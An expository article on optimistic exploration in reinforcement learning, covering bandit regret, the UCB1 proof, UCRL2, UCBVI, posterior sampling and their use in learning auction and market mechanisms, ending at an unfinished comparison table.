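# Optimism under uncertainty in reinforcement learning and its use for learning economic mechanisms and markets

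## Exploration, regret and the optimism rule

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well from the results of its own actions. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and uses what it has seen so far to choose its next action. It learns nothing about an option it never tries, but it loses reward each time it tries a poor one. Optimism in the face of uncertainty is one way to handle this trade-off between exploring and exploiting. The agent acts as if each unknown quantity had the most favourable value that the data still allow. Researchers have proved that, for a wide range of problems, an agent following this rule loses little reward while it learns.

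The same trade-off arises in economics. An auctioneer may not know how often people will click on an advertisement, and a cloud provider may not know how much a given level of service is worth to a customer, who may not know either. So researchers have tried to run auctions and markets with optimistic learning algorithms. Whether that works depends on what the auctioneer has to learn. The simplest case, where optimism clearly works, comes first.

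### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

That case is the multi-armed bandit. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that the name comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms. An ordinary slot machine has one arm and is called a "bandit" because it takes players' money. The imagined machine has A arms. Arm a pays a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean μ(a) that the player does not know. In each of T rounds, the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward, a restriction called bandit feedback.

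Lai and Robbins considered clinical trials a more worthwhile setting, with treatments as arms and patients as rounds. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) adds a news site that chooses a headline and a shop that chooses a price. In some of its examples, the learner also gets information about options it did not choose. A customer who buys at one price would have bought at any lower price, so the shop learns from a sale about prices it did not offer. An investor who buys one stock can see how all the others moved, and so does not need to explore.

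Regret measures what the player loses by not knowing the best arm in advance. Write μ* for the largest mean and a_t for the arm pulled in round t. Then

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

If regret grows in proportion to T, the player keeps losing a fixed amount per round. Sublinear regret means the average loss per round goes to zero, and theorists usually require at least this of a learning algorithm.

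Pulling an arm in a bandit doesn't affect later rounds, but many other decisions do affect what happens later. For example, a seller who sells her last unit today has nothing to sell tomorrow. The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. The action yields a reward and determines the probability of each possible next state. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) describes the episodic version, in which the agent plays K episodes of H steps each and the process restarts after each episode.

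A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state and every step. Its value function V^π_h(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, for an agent in state s that follows π. The Q-function Q^π_h(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that takes action a first, whatever π prescribes, and follows π afterwards. A star marks the values under the best policy. They satisfy the Bellman equations,

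Q*_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V*_{h+1}(s′), with V*_h(s) = max_a Q*_h(s, a),

where r is the reward, P gives the transition probabilities, and the value after the last step is zero. An agent that knows r and P can solve these equations backwards from the final step, a procedure called dynamic programming.

Suppose a seller has one unit and two days to sell it. On either day, the unit sells with probability 0.4 at a price of 10 and with probability 0.8 at a price of 6. On the second day the low price is better, with an expected return of 4.8 against 4, so holding the unit at the start of that day is worth 4.8. On the first day the Q-value of the high price is 4 + 0.6 × 4.8 = 6.88, and the Q-value of the low price is 4.8 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 5.76. The high price is better on the first day, despite its lower immediate expected return, because an unsold unit is still worth 4.8 on the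 second day.

Regret in an episodic MDP is the sum over episodes of V*_1(s_1) − V^{π_k}_1(s_1), where s_1 is the starting state and π_k is the agent's policy in episode k. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step per episode, and in that case the two definitions of regret agree. Algorithms for full MDPs have to propagate optimistic value estimates backwards through the Bellman equations, but the bandit is enough to show why exploration is necessary and why optimism leads to it.

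### Why greedy choice fails

The obvious strategy, pulling the arm with the best average so far, can have expected regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds T. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, the other gives 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. The learner starts by pulling each arm once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm returns 0 and the worse arm returns 1. The learner then never pulls the better arm again, because its average stays at zero while the worse arm's average stays above zero. Each pull of the worse arm loses 0.1 in expected reward, so the expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.1 × T = 0.02T.

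*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a similar example and traces the failure to partial feedback. If the learner saw the rewards of both arms in every round, the neglected arm's average would become accurate and greedy choice would do well. Under bandit feedback, an underestimate can persist because the learner stops choosing the arm and so never collects the data that would correct it, whereas an overestimate leads the learner to choose the arm and observe rewards that correct the estimate.

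*Bandit Social Learning* (2023), which studies customers who each pick what looks best to them, gives general results on the failure of the greedy algorithm. The failures persist with substantial probability even after many initial samples, not just after a single pull. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether customers would avoid these failures if each made several decisions in a row, and so had a reason of her own to experiment. In its model there are two arms with 0–1 rewards, everyone sees the full history, and each pull carries a small cost. For any fixed number of decisions per customer, the crowd still abandons the better arm with positive probability on essentially every instance of the problem, and regret averaged over the prior is linear. This is a fairly discouraging result for a market platform, because the exploration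 customers do for their own benefit may not be enough.

But greedy choice succeeds in some settings. Those listed by Banihashem and colleagues include problems where the circumstances of each round vary enough to make the learner try different arms, and problems with very many nearly optimal arms. Even where greedy choice fails, it may fail only rarely. In an example from *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the greedy learner's expected regret is linear because it misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01, but with probability 0.81 it has no regret after the first pulls.

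A learner can also force itself to explore. Robbins proposed such a rule for two arms in 1952. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes the rule as playing the arm that appears better, except at a sparse set of times fixed beforehand, when the learner plays the arm with fewer trials. In a cruder rule, explore-then-commit, the learner pulls each arm N times, then plays the arm with the best average for all remaining rounds. Exploration adds at most N·A to the regret. Afterwards the error in each average is of order √(ln T / N), so the remaining rounds add at most about T·√(ln T / N). A larger N raises the first term and lowers the second. Slivkins balances the two and obtains regret of order T^(2/3)·(A ln T)^(1/3).

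This regret is sublinear, but the schedule wastes trials because it gives a clearly bad arm as many as a promising one. The ε-greedy rule, which chooses an arm at random with a small constant probability, has the same defect, and its regret is linear because the random choices never stop.

### The UCB1 rule and its proof

Optimism lets the results decide how much to explore. The standard algorithm is UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound, and it comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The learner pulls each arm once. After t pulls in total, of which N(a) went to arm a, it computes for every arm the index

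U(a) = average reward of a + √(2 ln t / N(a))

and pulls the arm with the highest index. The second term is the bonus. It is large for an arm with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. An arm can earn a pull because its average is high or because the learner knows little about it, and there is no need to decide which of the two reasons applies.

In the unlucky start, the better arm is at 0 and the worse arm at 1 after one pull each, and UCB1 also pulls the worse arm next. Suppose that arm pays 1 every time, which delays the return to the better arm the longest. After six pulls, one of the better arm and five of the worse, the better arm's index is √(2 ln 6) ≈ 1.89 and the worse arm's is 1 + √(2 ln 6 / 5) ≈ 1.85. UCB1 therefore returns to the better arm on the seventh pull, and sooner if the worse arm pays less.

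The logarithm makes the bonus of a neglected arm rise slowly without limit, so no arm is excluded for good. Without this growth, a bad enough start could still exclude the best arm permanently, and *Bandit Social Learning* proves that algorithms with confidence intervals of such constant relative width must fail. By the same analysis, pessimism, which means acting on lower confidence bounds, is no use for exploration because it marks down exactly the arms that need more trials. Pessimism is useful when the learner has a fixed data set and cannot collect more.

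The regret bound follows from a short three-step argument that recurs in almost every proof about optimistic algorithms. The version below follows Slivkins, who simplifies it by replacing t in the logarithm with T, the known number of rounds. Here b_t(a) = √(2 ln T / N(a)) is the bonus, U_t(a) is the index in round t, and a* is an arm with the largest mean.

First, the index exceeds the true mean with high probability. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expectation. It implies that the average of a fixed number of pulls differs from μ(a) by more than the bonus with probability at most 2/T⁴. But the number of pulls is random, because it depends on earlier rewards. Slivkins therefore imagines that each arm's rewards are already written on a tape and applies the inequality at every possible stopping point. The failure probabilities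 sum to at most 2/T² over all arms and stopping points. These failures add at most 2/T to expected regret, so the rest of the proof can ignore them.

Second, the loss in a round is at most twice the bonus of the arm pulled. The reason is a chain of inequalities:

μ* ≤ U_t(a*) ≤ U_t(a_t) ≤ μ(a_t) + 2·b_t(a_t).

The first inequality holds because the best arm's index overestimates its mean, and the second because the learner pulled the arm with the highest index. The third holds because the pulled arm's observed average is at most one bonus above its true mean, and the index adds another bonus. Subtracting μ(a_t) from both ends leaves the loss in that round on the left. The resulting bound does not include the best arm's bonus, which helps because the learner may know very little about that arm.

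Third, the bonuses add up slowly. The first pull of an arm loses at most 1. Every later pull loses at most 2√(2 ln T / N(a)), and N(a) goes up by one each time. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√m is less than 2√m, an arm with m pulls loses at most 1 + 4√(2m ln T) in all. The total over arms is greatest when the T pulls spread evenly, and then

R(T) ≤ A + 4√(2AT ln T).

Under the optimism rule, regret over T rounds grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the T^(2/3) rate of explore-then-commit gives 10,000.

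### What the argument requires

The second step works only for objectives with two properties. The learner must be seeking the largest value of something, so that overestimates of the individual options give an upper bound on that value. And when the learner acts on the overestimates and does badly, the bad result must come from the option whose estimate was too high, so that the estimate falls.

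The VCG rule for setting payments instead requires the learner to find the gap between two maxima. If both maxima are overestimates, their difference can err in either direction. If the aim is a competitive equilibrium, with prices at which no good is over-demanded, a price can be wrong by being too high or too low, and the chain of inequalities does not bound the error. The learner may also lack data. Some mechanisms need to know what would have happened without a certain bidder, and serving that bidder in every round reveals little about this. In such cases an author must either find another quantity that an overestimate does bound or explore by different means, and several of the economic results depend on this choice.

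For bandits, the regret bound from this argument is close to the best possible. Slivkins proves that for any algorithm there is a problem on which expected regret is at least of order √(AT). On a fixed problem, UCB1 does much better than that worst case. Let Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) be the gap between the mean rewards of the best arm and arm a. It takes few pulls to identify an arm with a large gap as inferior. Auer and colleagues prove that UCB1's expected regret after T rounds is at most the sum of 8 ln T / Δ(a) over the inferior arms, plus a term that does not depend on T.

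With the arms that pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to about 80 ln T. After a million rounds the UCB1 bound is about 1,100, while the greedy learner has lost at least 20,000 in expectation. After 10,000 rounds the bound is about 740 and the greedy minimum is 200. The two are equal at around 43,000 rounds. Neither figure is the actual regret, since the first is an upper bound and the second a lower bound. They do suggest that a guarantee of this kind is most informative over long runs, and a market may provide only a few thousand rounds.

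Auer and colleagues also ran experiments on seven problems with two or ten arms, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 pulls each. A version of ε-greedy that makes random choices less often over time almost always performed best when they tuned it to the problem. Its performance deteriorated quickly when they did not, and it suffered when there were many inferior arms of differing quality. A variant of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to each arm's observed variance did about as well in most cases without such tuning, and substantially better than plain UCB1, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. The case for optimism in bandits therefore rests mainly on decent performance without knowledge of the problem and on the proven regret bound for plain UCB1, rather than on achieving the best results.

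### Origins, and an alternative that uses chance

Using upper confidence bounds to choose actions goes back to Lai and Robbins. Their rule cycles through the arms and compares the upper bound of the arm whose turn it is with the estimated mean of the current leader. If the upper bound is lower, the learner plays the leader; otherwise it plays the arm whose turn it is. They also proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any rule that does reasonably well on every problem. For the 0.6 and 0.5 arms, their formula gives a minimum of about 4.9 ln T in the long run. The UCB1 guarantee of 80 ln T is also logarithmic, but its constant is about 16 times larger.

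The original indices were hard to compute, and the results held only in the limit. Agrawal simplified the index in 1995, and Auer and colleagues contributed a simple rule with a bound that holds after any number of rounds.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, state the principle more generally, in terms of whole environments. The learner considers all the environments consistent with the data, picks the most favourable one, and takes the action that would be best there. Szepesvári's *Explore or Exploit* presents this loop as a recipe for decision problems in general. In a bandit, an environment is a list of the arms' mean rewards, and the most favourable list sets each mean to its upper confidence bound, which gives UCB1. In an MDP, the environment also includes the transition probabilities, so an optimistic agent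 may also assume that its actions lead to good states.

Thompson sampling acts on a random plausible environment instead of the most favourable one. William Thompson introduced it in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. The learner starts from a prior distribution over the unknown means, updates it after each reward, draws one set of means from the updated distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest drawn mean. In the earlier example of an unlucky start, the better arm fails once and the worse arm succeeds once. With a uniform prior for each arm, the learner then returns to the better arm in the next round with probability 1/6, the chance that its draw exceeds the worse arm's. An uncertain arm has a widely spread distribution, so occasional high draws lead the learner to try it without any explicit bonus. Foster and Rakhlin prove that regret averaged over the prior is at most √(AT ln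 A) if the prior is the true one.

### The economic vocabulary

Auctions and markets add people with their own interests. The definitions here follow *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023). The n agents are now the participants in the market, not the learner. An outcome specifies what each agent receives. Agent i values an outcome at v_i and pays p_i, so her utility is v_i − p_i. The seller's utility is the sum of the payments plus the seller's own value for the outcome, which is negative if supplying it is costly. A mechanism is a rule that chooses the outcome and the payments, usually based on what the agents report.

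Social welfare is the sum of all utilities, including the seller's, so payments cancel out. Suppose a seller can supply one item at a cost of 2, and Ana values it at 8 and Ben at 5. If Ana gets the item at price p, her utility is 8 − p and the seller's is p − 2, so welfare is 6 and the price only determines how they divide it. If Ben gets the item, welfare is 3. A mechanism is efficient if it picks the outcome with the highest welfare when everyone reports honestly, which in this example means giving the item to Ana.

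The payment rule also determines whether participants report honestly. If the winner pays her own bid, Ana gains nothing by bidding her true value of 8, and would do better to bid just over 5. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, Ana's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she has no reason to bid below her value. A mechanism is truthful if no participant can gain by misreporting. In the strong form of the definition, this holds whatever the others report. A mechanism is individually rational if no truthful participant is worse off for taking part, so Ana never pays more than 8 when she bids truthfully.

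All this assumes that the agents know their values. Kandasamy and colleagues consider customers who share a computing cluster and learn what a level of service is worth only by using it, with noise from traffic and machine failures. The mechanism has to learn these values from the bandit feedback that customers report after each round, and customers may profit by distorting their reports, perhaps by accepting losses in early rounds to gain in later ones. The mechanism may also overcharge a customer because its estimate of her value is wrong. Because exact truthfulness and exact individual rationality are hard to achieve under these conditions, Kandasamy and colleagues use asymptotic versions, which require that the total an agent could gain by misreporting, or lose by taking part, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

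## Model-based optimism: UCRL2 and UCBVI

Random exploration wastes trials in a bandit but still finds the best arm, whereas in an MDP it can take so long that it is useless. Suppose an agent must take H correct steps along a chain to reach the only reward, and at each step one of two actions moves it forward while the other ends the episode. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 1/2^H, so for H = 20 it needs about a million episodes on average to see the reward once. The ε-greedy rule is no better, because all its estimates are equal until the first reward arrives.

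Now suppose the agent treats every untried action as if it led to the reward. If it knows that outcomes are not random, it fails at most 20 times, since each failure reveals a wrong action and each step has only one. This requires planning, because the prospect of learning something at step 15 has to affect the choice at step 1. In later episodes, the agent repeats the actions it knows are right only to reach the first step where it doesn't yet know which action is right. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that undirected exploration can take exponentially long in general, and that almost all the algorithms with polynomial guarantees at the time relied on optimism.

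Model-based algorithms estimate the transition probabilities from visit counts and use the estimates to plan optimistically. UCRL2 makes the transition probabilities optimistic, while UCBVI keeps the estimated probabilities and adds a bonus to the values.

### A common scale for the bounds

Published regret bounds for MDPs are hard to compare because some papers use T for the number of steps and others for the number of episodes, and only some let transition probabilities differ between steps of an episode. Below, T = KH is the number of steps, transition probabilities may differ between steps, and the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. An algorithm designed for identical transition probabilities at every step still works if it treats each state at each step as a separate state, but this replaces S with HS in the leading term of its regret bound.

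On this scale, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the minimax lower bound, the regret that every algorithm must suffer on at least one MDP of a given size. It is of order

√(H³SAK) = H√(SAT),

or HK if that is smaller, since no episode can lose more than H. The bandit bound makes the formula plausible. Imagine an MDP in which each episode amounts to picking one of HSA combinations of state, action and step, and the pick decides whether the agent earns a reward of order H. That is a bandit with HSA arms, K pulls and rewards H times larger, so its regret is of order H√(HSA·K).

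### UCRL2: planning in the best plausible model

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced UCRL2 in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. They study an agent that acts for T steps without restarts. Regret is T·ρ* minus the agent's total reward, where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy achieves.

Without restarts, a poor action can leave the agent in a state that takes a long time to return from. Jaksch and colleagues measure this with the diameter D, the longest average time needed to get from any state to any other when the agent uses the fastest policy for each pair. If the fastest way back from some state takes 50 steps on average, D is at least 50. If a state is impossible to leave, D is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

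The agent works in phases. At the start of a phase, at step t, it has visited state s and taken action a there N(s, a) times, and it has estimates r̂ and p̂ of the mean rewards and transition probabilities (UCRL2 learns the rewards too). It then forms the set of all MDPs whose rewards r̃ and probabilities p̃ satisfy

|r̃(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2N(s, a)),

Σ_s′ |p̃(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N(s, a)),

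where δ is the failure probability the user accepts. With high probability, the true MDP is in this set. The agent looks for the model and policy that together give the highest average reward, and follows that policy for the whole phase.

The search over infinitely many models splits into a small problem for each state and action. Suppose an action leads to three states worth 10, 6 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities may change by at most 0.2 in total. The most favourable choice moves 0.1 of probability from the worst state to the best, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and raises the expected value from 6.8 to 7.8. Jaksch and colleagues build this step into ordinary value iteration, and each sweep takes about S²A operations.

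A phase ends when some state-action pair has been visited as many times during the phase as before it. So no pair's visit count more than doubles in a phase, except when the pair is visited for the first time, and the number of phases is at most SA·log₂(8T/SA). With 10 states and 4 actions, the agent changes its policy at most about 700 times in a million steps. Limiting policy changes saves computation and is also necessary for the proof, because each change can add up to D to the regret.

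The proof extends the one for UCB1. If the true MDP is in the set, the average reward in the optimistic model is at least ρ*, up to a small tolerance in the planning. The regret of a phase is therefore at most the amount by which the model overstates what the policy earns. The overstatement at each step is at most the error in the transition probabilities times the spread of the state values. That spread cannot exceed D: from the worse of two states, the agent could travel to the better one in D steps on average, and it would forgo at most 1 per step on the way. The error in the probabilities is of order √(S/N), and the sum of 1/√N over all visits is of order √(SAT). Multiplying these gives D·√S·√(SAT), and with its constants the bound is

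regret ≤ 34·D·S·√(AT ln(T/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) on some MDP, for sufficiently large S, A, D and T. UCRL2's upper bound is larger by a factor of √(DS), ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, and its constant is also much larger. With D = 10, 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the upper bound exceeds T, the largest possible regret, until T reaches about 1.1 billion steps, so at realistic sample sizes the bound is informative only about how regret grows.

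Two further regret bounds for UCRL2 matter for applications. If the best policy beats the second best by a gap g in average reward, expected regret is logarithmic in T, of order D²S²A·ln T / g. If the MDP changes ℓ − 1 times, restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule keeps regret to order ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·DS√A.

Neu and Pike-Burke give UCRL2's regret in the episodic setting as S√(H³AT). This exceeds the lower bound, H√(SAT), by a factor of √(HS), and UCBVI removes this factor.

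### UCBVI: a bonus inside value iteration

UCBVI stands for upper confidence bound value iteration. Before each episode, the agent computes the observed transition frequencies P̂_h(s′ | s, a) and works backwards from the last step:

Q_h(s, a) = min{ H − h + 1, r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂_h(s′ | s, a)·V_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s, a) }, with V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a).

This is dynamic programming with a bonus b added to the reward and a cap on the value, since no policy can earn more than 1 on each remaining step. The agent plays the action with the highest Q-value at every step. Because V_{h+1} includes the bonuses from later steps, an unexplored action at the end of the chain raises the value of every state that leads to it, and the agent heads towards it from step 1.

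The simpler of the two bonuses in Azar and colleagues comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is proportional to H·L/√N, where L is a logarithmic factor and N is the number of visits. They prove by backward induction that the resulting values are optimistic. After the last step, the estimated and true values are both zero. Suppose that V_{h+1} is at least V*_{h+1} in every state, and let a* be the best action in state s. Unless the cap applies, in which case there is nothing to prove,

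V_h(s) ≥ r_h(s, a*) + P̂V_{h+1} + b ≥ r_h(s, a*) + P̂V*_{h+1} + b ≥ r_h(s, a*) + PV*_{h+1} = V*_h(s),

where P̂V is short for the average of V over next states under the estimated probabilities, and PV for the average under the true ones. The second inequality holds because an average of larger numbers is larger. The third holds if the bonus covers the error (P − P̂)V*_{h+1}.

UCBVI gains its factor of √S from that last condition. V*_{h+1} is unknown but fixed, so P̂V*_{h+1} is an ordinary average of bounded numbers, and its error is of order H/√N however many states there are. UCRL2 instead bounds the error in the whole vector of S probabilities, which protects against every possible value function and is stronger than necessary.

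For the regret, optimism again lets the proof replace the unknown V* with the computed V. The remaining difference, between the computed value and what the policy π really earns, satisfies

V_h − V^π_h ≤ b + (P̂ − P)V*_{h+1} + (P̂ − P)(V_{h+1} − V*_{h+1}) + P(V_{h+1} − V^π_{h+1}).

The final term is the same difference one step later, so the proof can unroll the inequality to the end of the episode. The bonus covers the error on V*, so these two terms are of the same size. The remaining term, the error in P̂ applied to the error in V, is harder to bound because the agent computes both P̂ and V from the same data. Azar and colleagues bound it by a fraction 1/H of the next step's difference plus a term of order SH²/N. The fractions compound to a factor of at most e over the episode. The SH²/N terms add up to roughly H³S²A, which hardly grows with K but can be very large.

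The leading term is then the sum of the bonuses. There are HSA combinations of state, action and step, so the sum of 1/√N over T visits is of order √(HSAT), and the regret is of order H·√(HSAT) = √(H³SAT). This is still a factor of √H above the lower bound.

Azar and colleagues remove the √H with a bonus based on variance. The Hoeffding bonus allows for next-state values spread over the whole range from 0 to H at every step. If they were, the variances of the next-state values would add up to order H³ over an episode. But they can't be that large at every step. By the law of total variance, the expected sum of these variances equals the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most H² because the total lies between 0 and H. If everything depends on one coin flip at step 5, for instance, the variance is large at step 5 and zero afterwards. With a bonus of about √(variance × L /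 N), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of bonuses by the square root of (total variance) × (sum of 1/N). Up to logarithms this is

√(KH² · HSA) = H√(SAT),

which matches the lower bound.

The agent doesn't know the variance of V*, so it uses the empirical variance of its own estimates. An optimistic estimate may vary less across states than V* does, in which case the bonus would be too small and the induction would fail. Azar and colleagues therefore add a second bonus to cover the possible shortfall, and prove a preliminary regret bound to show how large that bonus has to be.

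These results assume that the agent sees the results of an episode before the next one begins. In practice this may not hold. For example, a shop may learn of a purchase long after making the recommendation that led to it. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for optimistic model-based algorithms, random delays add a term proportional to the expected delay to the regret bound, without changing the leading term.

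### Optimistic models and optimistic values are equivalent

Neu and Pike-Burke prove that any algorithm that plans in the best model of a confidence set, as UCRL2 does, is also an algorithm that adds bonuses to values, as UCBVI does. The result requires that the set limit how far the probabilities can be from their estimates under a suitable convex measure, such as the total deviation that UCRL2 uses.

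They begin with a maximisation. The unknowns are a model from the set and the probabilities with which the agent visits each state-action pair at each step, and the objective is the expected reward. The problem isn't convex, because it multiplies the unknown transition probabilities by the unknown visit probabilities. If one treats each product as a single variable, the constraints become convex and linear-programming duality applies. The dual problem is to find the smallest V_1 at the starting state such that, for all states, actions and steps,

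V_h(s) ≥ r_h(s, a) + P̂V_{h+1} + CB_h(s, a),

where CB_h(s, a) is the most by which a plausible change in the transition probabilities could raise the expected value of the next state. Dynamic programming solves this exactly as it does in UCBVI. In the example with three states worth 10, 6 and 0, shifting probability raised the expected value from 6.8 to 7.8, so the equivalent bonus is 1.

The equivalence makes model-based optimism easier to compute, but it does not by itself improve the regret. A set wide enough to contain the true transition probabilities still produces a bonus with the extra √S factor. According to Howson and colleagues, UCRL2's implicit bonus covers the estimation error for both the optimistic value function and V*, while UCBVI's smaller bonus covers it only for V*. UCBVI's proof has to handle the difference separately, which produces the large lower-order term.

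### The case for posterior sampling

Posterior sampling applies Thompson's idea to MDPs. The agent keeps a probability distribution over MDPs, draws one at the start of each episode, and follows the best policy for that MDP until the episode ends. Because it doesn't redraw mid-episode, it can also carry out the long, directed sequences of actions that the chain requires.

*On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) argues that randomized exploration is more sensible than the optimistic algorithms in use. In its main example, an agent chooses between a high road with a certain reward of 1 and a low road with uncertain rewards over τ steps. The uncertainties are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ/√τ, so their total has standard deviation σ. An optimistic algorithm adds a bonus proportional to σ/√τ at each step, so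 the bonuses sum to a multiple of σ√τ.

With σ = 0.3 and τ = 25, the low road beats the high road with probability about 1 in 2,300. But with bonuses of one standard deviation per step, the low road's optimistic value is 1.5, so the optimistic agent takes it. Posterior sampling takes it about once in 2,300 episodes. The paper's other example shows the same fault across states. An action leads to one of many equally likely states, and the algorithm averages their standard deviations when it should average the variances. In the paper's simulations on RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer must swim upstream to reach the best reward, posterior sampling learns much faster than UCRL2.

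UCRL2 is a weak baseline because it has both the superfluous √S and √H factors. UCBVI's variance bonuses are smaller, but it still adds them up along the path, so the example of the two roads applies to it too. Its regret bound shows that, in the worst case, adding them up increases regret by no more than logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. Osband and Van Roy themselves expect that an optimistic algorithm could combine uncertainties correctly and do at least as well as posterior sampling, but that it might be computationally intractable.

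The other reply, from Azar and colleagues, is that the results for plain posterior sampling bounded only the regret averaged over the prior. The optimistic bounds hold for each MDP separately. This objection is now somewhat weaker. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) lists two randomised algorithms from 2022, SSR and OPSRL, whose worst-case regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Both achieve this by making their random estimates optimistic with high probability. It therefore seems likely that randomness is often the more efficient way to explore and that most of the worst-case proofs still rely on optimism.

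### What optimism cannot achieve on a particular problem

A worst-case bound covers the hardest MDP of a given size, and most MDPs are easier. The bound for UCB1 depended on the gap between each arm and the best one. The natural counterpart in an MDP is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the loss from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Earlier bounds for optimistic algorithms contained a term of order log K / gap for every state-action pair. For pairs with a gap of zero, they used the smallest positive gap in the whole MDP.

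*Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can be far too pessimistic. For example, a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded junction will crash, and steering then makes only a small difference. A good learner doesn't need to learn how best to steer there, because it will soon stop running red lights. In the paper's formal example, one action in the first state earns c + ε, and the other leads to a second state where the choice is between ε and 0. The old bounds are of order log K / ε, as if the agent had to learn to tell ε from 0. The new bound is of order log K / c. With c = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and K = 1,000,000 episodes, these come to about 14,000 and 28, leaving out constants and factors of H. The new bound replaces the gap at a state-action pair with the average loss per step on the way there, whenever that average is larger.

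Dann and colleagues also show that optimistic algorithms have a limit that better analysis cannot remove. In MDPs with deterministic transitions, a learner can in principle collect data without incurring regret by following different optimal policies, but optimistic algorithms do not fully exploit this. The paper constructs an MDP on which regret of order log K / ε is achievable, but any optimistic algorithm with failure probability δ has expected regret of at least order S·log(1/δ) / ε. For a guarantee over K episodes one usually sets δ to about 1/K, so the optimistic algorithm is worse by a factor of S. The problem disappears if the optimal policy is unique. The bounds for optimistic algorithms can also contain S divided by the smallest gap, even when only one state has a gap that small. An algorithm that eliminates bad actions one by one avoids this.

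This is consistent with the worst-case optimality of UCBVI, but it means that an algorithm can match the minimax bound and still be S times slower than necessary on an easy problem.

### How close the bounds are now

UCBVI's regret bound matches the lower bound only after a burn-in period, because it includes the lower-order term H³S²A. Zhang and colleagues give the burn-in as K ≥ S³AH³, where K is the number of episodes. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, this is 32 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Below about 160,000 episodes, the UCBVI bound is weaker than the trivial bound HK.

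Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in in 2023. They analyse a modified version of MVP (monotonic value propagation), an optimistic algorithm that also uses variance bonuses but updates its estimates only when a visit count has doubled. For every K ≥ 1, its regret is at most of order min(√(SAH³K), HK), up to logarithmic factors. In the example, the guarantee improves on the trivial one after about 800 episodes. Earlier proofs required far more data than the number of entries in the estimated model, which has about S² for each action and step. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement by tracking a coarse summary of the visit counts, which they call a profile. This lets them separate the error in the estimated model from the error in the values computed with it.

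The ranking was reversed in the simulations in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025), which compared the algorithms on random MDPs with 3 states and 3 actions and on a RiverSwim with 5 states. UCBVI with variance bonuses did far better than MVP, whose regret on RiverSwim was still growing linearly at the end of the run. On the random MDPs, MVP's regret began to level off only with a million episodes. The paper also tightened the constants in UCBVI's bonuses without changing the order of the bound, and this alone cut regret on RiverSwim by nearly half. The problems were tiny and the runs few, but the results suggest that at feasible sample sizes the constants matter more than the burn-in term.

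Zamir and colleagues closed the remaining logarithmic gap in October 2026. The usual bonus contains a fixed factor of about ln K, so that the estimates are optimistic at all steps of all episodes at once. Their algorithm, MORE-UCBVI, uses a bonus whose main part is about

√( (variance / n) · ln( B / (n · variance) ) ), with B = HK/(SA),

where n is the number of visits, and the logarithm never falls below 1. The logarithm shrinks as visits accumulate, so the value estimates may now dip below the true values. The proof shows that such a shortfall grows only slightly as it passes back through the Bellman equations, and that its total cost is no larger than the regret from overestimation. Expected regret is then of order √(H³SAK) plus a lower-order term H³S²A(ln K)², with no logarithm in the leading term. OpenAI's ChatGPT models helped the team to remove factors of log H and log S.

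So the algorithm with the best rate in the leading term is only approximately optimistic, and it is not yet practical. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, a billion episodes and the published constants, the first-step bonus stays above its cap of 10 until the agent has tried an action nearly 80 million times in the same state. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants.

| Algorithm | Source | Leading term of regret | Matches the lower bound H√(SAT) |
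|---|---|---|---|
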